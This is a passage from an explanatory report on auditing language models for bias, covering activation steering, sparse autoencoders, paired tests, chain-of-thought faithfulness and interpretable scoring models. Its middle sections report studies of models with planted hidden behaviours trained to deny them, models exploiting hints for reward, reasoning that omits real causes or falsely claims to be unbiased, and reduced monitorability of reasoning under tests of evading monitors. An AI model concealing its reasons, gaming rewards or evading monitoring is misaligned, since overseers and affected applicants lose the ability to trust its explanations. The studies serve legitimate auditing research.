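When steering the model, they removed explicit statements of gender or race from the prompt or made them neutral. They took the gender direction from sentences about gender stereotypes and the race direction from sentences in the two dialects.

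Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, where most differences were below one percentage point, so neither method reports bias everywhere. Their results differed on credit. For the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender lowered the probability of a bad rating for women by only 0.7 points, while steering gave a slope of −5.1.

They disagreed even more about convictions. A positive number in this table means more convictions for Black defendants.

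| Model | Paired test, dialect | Paired test, stated race | Steering, direction from dialects | Steering, direction from texts on racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

### Checking the internal result with names

To check whether the credit result was real, Cyberey and colleagues replaced gender in the 1,000 profiles with first names. They used US birth records to calculate what share of the babies given each name were girls. Names with a higher share of girls tended to lie further towards the feminine end of the models' gender directions, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82.

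The bias was larger when the names were more strongly gendered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between female and male names was 0.5 points when the researchers left out only the most ambiguous names, 1.3 points with names that belonged to one sex at least 90% of the time, and 4.3 points with names that belonged almost entirely to one sex. In a finance model, tests that stated the gender had suggested a bias of 1.1 points against women, but tests with steering and with names both showed a bias in their favour.

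This is good evidence that steering had detected a real dependence. Still, the names test only compares inputs with outputs, so anyone with black-box access could have run it. Steering gave the researchers a reason to run it, much as heatmaps led others to swap the markers on X-rays. The jump from 1.3 to 4.3 points is large for a small change in the names. Names also carry information about age and ethnicity, so gender may not explain the whole jump.

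The conviction results have no such support. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, the opposite of what steering suggested. Cyberey and colleagues think the paired tests conflict partly because the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. Developers may also have trained the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race openly. If so, steering might reveal a bias that appears only when race is implicit, but someone would have to find realistic sentences that produce it.

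### What an internal sensitivity proves

The figure of 19.7 for Saul-7B depends heavily on the choice of direction. A second direction, from texts in which people wrote as members of their own or another racial group, gave 4.6 for the same task. Cyberey and colleagues say the results differ because the two directions come from different layers and have different scales. For the other models, the two directions gave results within about half a point of each other on convictions. Steering gave the same sign each time, but the size of Saul-7B's bias remains very uncertain.

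A direction may also represent more than the concept it is named after, so proxies can be a problem inside the model too. Because one of the dialect collections pairs Twitter posts with translations into mainstream English, the "race" direction could include informality.

Steering can also produce activations that no real case would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many different methods for changing activations. These activations can be harmless, but they can also trigger computations that are normally inactive. Suppose a credit model has an internal value for gender that always lies between −1 and 1 for real applicants, and the model deducts points only when the value exceeds 2. An auditor who steers the value to 3 will find a bias that doesn't affect any real applicant.

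Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by scaling λ to example texts, though they acknowledge those texts may not resemble the cases in a real audit. They also apply the same shift at every token, but in a real application the gender signal probably wouldn't be as strong in the words about savings as in those about marital status.

One of their checks is more encouraging. They calculated how much of the variation in credit ratings each other input explained on its own:

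Sᵢ = Var( average output for each value of input i ) / Var( output )

For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history explained 0.33 of the variation without steering and 0.34 with it. Across all the models, steering changed the shares of the most important inputs by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. So steering left the relative importance of the other inputs almost unchanged, although this doesn't prove that the steered activations were realistic.

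A sensitivity found only inside a model shows that the output would change if the activations moved in a certain way. To show that applicants are treated differently, an auditor also needs evidence that real applications move the activations that way. The auditor can measure ρ for a sample of real applicants and test only values within the range found in that sample.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

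An auditor has to suspect a concept before looking for its direction. Sparse autoencoders make it possible to search more openly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction called a sparse feature, though it isn't an input to the model. Each f measures how active that sparse feature is, and most f values are zero. The constant b is the same for every activation, and ε is the part of the activation that the sum doesn't reproduce. People or other models then label each sparse feature based on the texts that activate it most.

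Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this method on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They gave the models hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for the sparse features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. An auditor might not have thought to test for these associations.

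The existing labels were less helpful. A sparse feature that responded to heart valve replacements had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", because whoever labelled it had used general text. Ahsan and Wallace had to produce new labels from clinical notes.

They then increased the activity of the race-related sparse feature while the models judged whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a sparse feature for white patients changed the shares by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt had asked the models to write down the patient's race before answering, and the steered models usually wrote that the patient was Black. Part of the effect may therefore come from the stated race, whose influence a paired test could measure directly.

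### Removing gender and race from a model

Looking inside a model may be more useful for repairing a bias than for finding one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier could not learn from those examples that only profession mattered.

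They used integrated gradients, applied to the activations instead of the inputs, to estimate how much the output would change if each sparse feature were set to zero. A person then read the texts that activated the most influential features, judged which features had nothing to do with profession, and set those to zero. The table gives the results on balanced data. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the model classified least accurately.

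| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing irrelevant sparse features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The method worked almost as well as training on balanced data, without needing such data. Its weak point is the remainder, ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced a similar classifier of biographies and found that parts of the remainder also affected its answer. Removing only the labelled sparse features could therefore leave some gender information behind.

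Results on medical tasks were mixed. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the race-related sparse feature to zero reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient's notes showed a risk of a particular condition, removing seven to nine race-related sparse features had no effect in three of five tests and a slight effect in the other two. A sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, the model's representation of race may be spread out and entangled with clinical information.

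*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions were the unreliable remedy for bias in hiring. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates, using real CVs with altered names. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple prompts, but often failed when the prompt also described the company's location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Llama's credit ratings also favoured women, so auditors shouldn't assume that bias always favours the same groups it did historically.

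The effect appeared in open-weight models and in leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. It persisted when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from the company description. Removing names from the CVs didn't eliminate it either, because the open-weight models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges.

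To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial examples. For each direction u, they changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. In the example with two numbers, this would set the first number to 2 for everyone. They did this at every layer and every token, and the differences in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually less than 1. The same directions also worked for the alumni groups, although the researchers had derived them from examples that didn't involve colleges.

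Setting the directions to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models, 1.1 for a third and 3.7 for a fourth. Setting them to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

It isn't clear why removal worked so much better for CVs than for patient notes. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, but that may not be the reason, since Ahsan and Wallace saw no improvement when they edited five layers instead of one. The two studies also used different models, tasks and methods. Paired tests with realistic prompts revealed the hiring bias, and access to the model's internals provided the remedy. A company that can only send queries to a rented commercial model can't apply this remedy itself.

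Removing group information can also do harm, as in the case of the employer who needed it to correct an unfair test. Ahsan and Wallace warn against making medical predictions completely independent of race, because some relevant clinical facts are associated with race.

### More than one internal explanation

Removing a concept can show that it affected the output, but not how the model used it. Researchers study how by looking for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that descriptions of individual activations leave out how components combine across layers.

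Finding one circuit isn't enough to establish how a model reaches a decision, because there may be others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different circuits in a network could each reproduce its behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Suppose a neural network learned the invented lender's rule and computed the postcode bonus in two separate places, either of which would be enough by itself. An auditor could find one, confirm that it explained every decision, and delete it without changing any decision. The auditor could also interpret the remaining computation as multiplying income by postcode, taking the smaller of the two, or checking that both are present. These operations give the same result when each feature is 0 or 1, and differ only if the features can take values in between.

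Even an auditor who can see the weights may therefore have to choose between explanations that fit equally well. The duplicate circuit is the more serious problem for someone trying to remove a bias. Repeating the paired test after the repair would reveal it.

### Auditors with and without internal access

In 2026, researchers in several studies planted hidden behaviours in models and measured how often auditors found them. The auditors were language models, so researchers could repeat the same audit with different tools.

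Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten inputs. Each model followed a secret rule that used between one and four of the inputs. An auditor saw ten random cases with the model's answers, then predicted its other decisions. When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time from the answers alone. Gradients raised this to 77.9%, and a refined version of them to 79.7%. Sparse features and circuit tracing gave 74.9% and 73.3%, no better than without them. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal tool.

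Zhong and colleagues found that scores from gradients reflected whether an input affected the decision, while scores from several other tools mostly reflected which input it was. A tool that detects a representation of gender in a model may therefore reveal nothing about whether gender affects the model's decisions.

The refined gradients gave their largest advantage, about 10 points, when the auditor had only three answered cases. The auditors also couldn't choose their cases. An auditor who could change inputs one at a time might have identified the relevant inputs without any internal tool.

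*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 larger models that had behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty and had been trained not to admit to them. An auditor that could only chat with the models identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without internal access, by using a helper model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models, particularly those that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but made results worse for those trained most strongly not to confess.

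One planted behaviour resembled group bias, because the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find it. The auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. This worked because many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

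Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and sparse features pointed to something closely related, programming problems and their expected outputs. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) made the closest comparison to a real bias audit in *How to train your model organism*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treat young patients more aggressively, or give Asian patients lower doses. The auditor started with ten biased answers and could question the model further. Race was the easiest bias to identify and age the hardest. All three internal tools they tried helped with race, but one, steering the model towards honesty, made the auditor worse at identifying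 the age bias.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the negative results in *Pando*. The training that planted the secret rules had damaged the models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, a tool that translates activations into words improved most on the models that recovered the most ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some internal tools may work better on undamaged models.

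*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether tools that help to find planted behaviours also help to find those that arise naturally. Cyberey and colleagues' audit has the opposite limitation, because nobody planted the biases it reports and so there is no known answer to check them against.

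## Can a language model be trusted to explain its own decisions?

The easiest way to find out why a language model rejected an applicant is to ask it. When Zhong and colleagues planted secret rules in models, asking the models worked better than any tool that examined their internals, but only for models that had learned to explain their rules truthfully.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, because each written step feeds into the next. However, the text can be an incomplete record of the decision, because a model can also respond to parts of the prompt that never appear in its written reasoning.

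Suppose a language model screens job applicants as if it gave one point for each year of experience, two for a professional certificate and one for a woman's name, and it invites anyone with at least seven points to an interview. Claire has four years' experience and the certificate, so she gets exactly seven. The model's explanation is that her experience and certificate make her a strong candidate. Both facts are true and counted in her favour, but the explanation leaves out her name, which was also a cause of the decision. If we change her name to Mark, the score falls to six and the model rejects the application.

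### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Experimenters can distinguish the reasons a model gives from the causes of its answer by adding a cue to the prompt. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, wanted to be helpful or to take the credit. If inserting the word "secretly" changes a model's answer from being helpful to taking the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

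An explanation shouldn't mention cues that made no difference, either. Otherwise a model could pass the test by listing everything in the prompt. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a correlation over many questions:

faithfulness = Corr(I, M)

I is 1 if the cue changed the answer and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the explanation mentions the cue and 0 otherwise. A model that always or never mentions the cue gets no credit.

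Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team added misleading cues to hard reasoning problems. In some prompts, the positions of the answers to the worked examples followed a pattern, while other prompts attributed an answer to an authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

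Those models had not been specially trained to reason. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two that had been, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The researchers also tested models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and found that their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

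Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and for each case another language model judged whether the tested model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
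|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the figures differ because the new hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model itself may have changed.

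The rates also depend heavily on the judging method. For the professor hint, a method that first searched for telltale phrases gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Apparently the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who also sees the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A rejected applicant would probably receive the answer and not the reasoning. Even access to both isn't enough, because neither mentioned the hint in 11.8% of cases, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

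Models are less likely to mention subtler cues in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts that contained someone's preference. All 15 were less likely to disclose that they were following the preference when the prompt implied it than when the prompt stated it. They were also less likely to disclose this when the preference came from a software tool instead of the user's message. This is a concern for hiring, where a name only implies a person's sex or ethnicity and the CV may reach the model through a tool.

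A model's reasoning can also contain a false denial of bias. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' own values influenced their answers to practical questions. When models estimated a quantity, the reasoning of Claude models included false claims of being unbiased, while that of Qwen models included explanations of how their values had biased the answer.

Newer models don't necessarily have more informative reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

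### Written reasons for biased hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks, whose realistic hiring prompts led models to favour Black and female candidates, also examined the models' written reasons. They searched the text for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, which selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either.

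Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a task is hard enough to require it. A model can't easily solve a long calculation without the intermediate steps, but it can justify either decision about most CVs. Still, in one test, asking for reasons removed the racial bias that a description of the company had caused. The bias came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

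The direction of a bias can depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each with male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it was acting as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Much of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter and in one of four acting as an expert.

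Keita and colleagues also found that the models' written recommendations described women with more words about warmth and fewer about agency. The models did this mostly because they repeated the added descriptions, so an auditor who compared only the wording of the explanations could easily misread the cause.

### Searching for biases that models don't mention

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, using only black-box access:

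1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, it rewrites many applications in two versions, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. It discards the feature if more than 30% of these cases cite it as a factor.
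5. A statistical test checks whether the differing decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain.

The last step is McNemar's test, which in its simplest form calculates

χ² = (n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ is the number of applications accepted only in the first version, and n₋ is the number accepted only in the second. Suppose a model judges 1,000 CVs, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's. It accepts 45 only with the woman's name and 15 only with the man's. The result is 30² / 60 = 15, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The net effect is 30 decisions in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Because 15 decisions went the other way, a single changed decision is weak evidence of bias. Arcuschin and colleagues also make the test stricter as the number of features grows, since testing many features would otherwise produce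 false alarms.

They applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In hiring, it found an unmentioned bias towards women in five models and towards candidates with Black-sounding names in five. It also found biases that earlier studies of the same CVs had not looked for. One model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In the loan task, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone. The effects across hiring, loans and university admissions were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

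Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its stated reason for rejecting one was insurmountable debt, and its stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had little reason to suspect bias.

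To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases. The search found 85% of the biases they told it to hide and correctly discarded all of those they told it to state openly. But the search can find only biases that the first model proposes.

Another weakness is that the method counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an applicant's background did change the decision, that denial would be more misleading than leaving the background out, yet the method would discard the case because it counts the background as disclosed.

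### Predicting the answers to changed questions

So far, these tests have looked for omissions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether an explanation is useful. A reader sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

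gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, the unfaithful explanation of the decision on Claire's application is that her four years' experience and certificate were just enough. The faithful explanation adds that a man would have needed another year. We assume that a reader given no explanation would predict the same decision as before.

| Change to Claire's application | Actual decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction from unfaithful explanation | Prediction from faithful explanation |
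|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name changed to Mark | Reject | Interview | Interview | Reject |
| Certificate removed | Reject | Interview | Reject | Reject |
| Two more years' experience | Interview | Interview | Interview | Interview |
| Name changed to Mark, and one more year's experience | Interview | Interview | Interview | Interview |
| **Correct predictions** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

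The faithful explanation has a gain of 100%. The unfaithful one still has a gain of 50% because it is right about the certificate, but it leads to the wrong prediction when only the name changes.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Most pairs came from real records that differed in one or two features, and five other language models read the explanations. All 18 models' explanations helped these readers, with gains from 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both human and model readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe that test's results as positive.

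This is evidence that explanations contain information about how models decide. It is consistent with the findings on unmentioned bias, because the unfaithful explanation of Claire's interview would have scored higher than any of the 18 models did. A bias that changes 3% of decisions has little effect on an average over many kinds of change.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In the income questions, though, changes to education and occupation were more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading, while changes to sex, race or age were not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the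 unfaithfulness they saw came from difficulty in describing complicated judgements, not from hiding social bias.

They also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that another model could not supply, by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another's. Another capable model could therefore have provided most of the benefit without access to the first model's reasoning.

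It isn't clear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better in two open-weight families, but they saw no clear trend among commercial models. Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and whether it disclosed hints.

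### Training models to describe themselves

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-description in a setting where they could measure the right answer. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose between one kind of thing, such as flats or refrigerators. Every person had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher value of

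score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where ω is the weight on a feature and o is the option's value for it. The models saw 50 choices for each person but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models were using from their new choices, and separately asked the models to report them. Because the weights were random, common sense couldn't reveal them.

| Correlation between reported weights and those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
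|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other people's weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't planted. When the models used their existing preferences to choose for 100 new people, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

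Models can describe some of the weights behind their decisions, even if they don't volunteer them. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. A correlation of 0.7 also allows large errors on individual features, and an employer would particularly care about an error on the applicant's name. The experiment didn't test weights on race or sex, which a model may have learned to avoid discussing.

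Cheah and colleagues' results suggest that predicting whether a cue will influence an answer and disclosing that influence are separate skills. They first trained two small models to predict whether a cue would change their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models still had trouble mentioning those cues in their explanations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for mentioning cues that had changed the answer and omitting cues that hadn't. This raised the faithfulness score from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a type of question not seen in training.

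The improvement mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of cue. Training two models to disclose the influence of randomly inserted words made one of them slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but didn't help the other. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. A developer who trained a model to disclose such cues would therefore still need to change the names on some CVs to test whether it discloses the effect of a name.

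## Would simpler models remove the need for explanations?

A lender could avoid unreliable explanations by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions such as bail and medical treatment should use these interpretable models, rather than a black box and a second model built to explain it.

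Rudin's central claim is that the second model, built to explain the black box, must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be an equally good model that people could read, and it could replace the black box. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is false, and the person who receives it can't tell that it is.

This happens with the invented lender. LIME's formula for the applicant who scored 80 was 7.2 + 46I + 10E + 16P. Someone with a steady income, a favoured postcode and short employment gets 69.2 points from the formula, just under the pass mark, but the lender gives that person 70 and approves the loan. The formula predicts the right decision for the other seven kinds of applicant.

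An explanation that accurately predicts a model's outputs may still use different features from the model. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a rule based on race could roughly match a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

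The argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly right, such as "with a favoured postcode you would have got the loan". Rudin objects that these counterfactual explanations don't help people combine a model's output with facts the model lacks. For example, a judge might know that a crime was unusually serious but not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

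### Reasons found after the decision

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023), the philosopher Boris Babic and the lawyer Glenn Cohen argue that post-hoc explanations, produced only after the fact, are neither unique nor sincere. At a 2022 panel, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such explanations to a court clerk's report that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. The clerk's reason fits the case but doesn't show what persuaded the judge.

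In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply this to LIME. If a lender refuses loans to Steve and Stacey, LIME fits a different linear formula to each case, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Babic et al. call the result a rationalisation.

That seems too strong. Even under a readable formula, two applicants can be refused for different reasons, since the invented lender's postcode bonus depends on income. LIME also gets its formula by querying the model, whereas the clerk could have made up the shirt. The objection that explanations aren't unique is harder to answer, because changing LIME's settings cut the postcode's share from 16 points to 10 for the same applicant.

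Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an inexact explanation can still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions and justify those decisions. Trials give only mixed support for the claim about accuracy.

Babic and colleagues don't think readability is enough either. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust such an algorithm, even though everyone could understand it. They would instead ask whether a system is reliable and whether it distributes benefits and harms in an ethically justified way.

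### Points and curves

One of Rudin's examples is a score for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for arrests under local ordinances, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. The risk is then

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

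A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9%.

A program called RiskSLIM chose both the features and the points. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of features used

A larger λ gives a shorter score. If the error is the share of wrong predictions, a λ of 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to remove one feature. With 20 candidate features there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scores, so the program has to rule out most of them without trying them.

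Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

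An additive model is more flexible, because it gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

To follow a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights to the constant β. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heatmaps. The invented lender's formula has one such term, 20IP.

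Readable models can still need explaining, as *No silver bullet* (2023) argues. A refused applicant who received the lender's formula would still have to work out which change would have led to approval.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate. But another system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

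Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used a model that relied on this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent patients with asthma home.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, perhaps something similar about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, even though the networks had a higher AUC on one dataset (0.86 versus 0.77).

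Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients, using 46 features and ten pairs of features, and tested it on another 4,352. This model too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can set the model's term for one of these conditions to zero, or redraw it, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might instead transfer its effect to a correlated feature, such as wheezing.

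A paired test that changed only the asthma entry would have exposed the fault in a neural network, but someone would have had to suspect asthma first. A doctor can look through all 56 terms of the additive model without suspecting any of them beforehand. Checking every term becomes impractical for large models. Caruana and colleagues used more than 4,000 terms in their model of hospital readmissions, so for each of three patients they showed only the six that raised the risk most.

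The doctor also has to recognise that a curve is wrong for the model's intended use. In an interview with NCMJ, a medical journal, Caruana said every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen such patterns.

### Can readable weights mislead?

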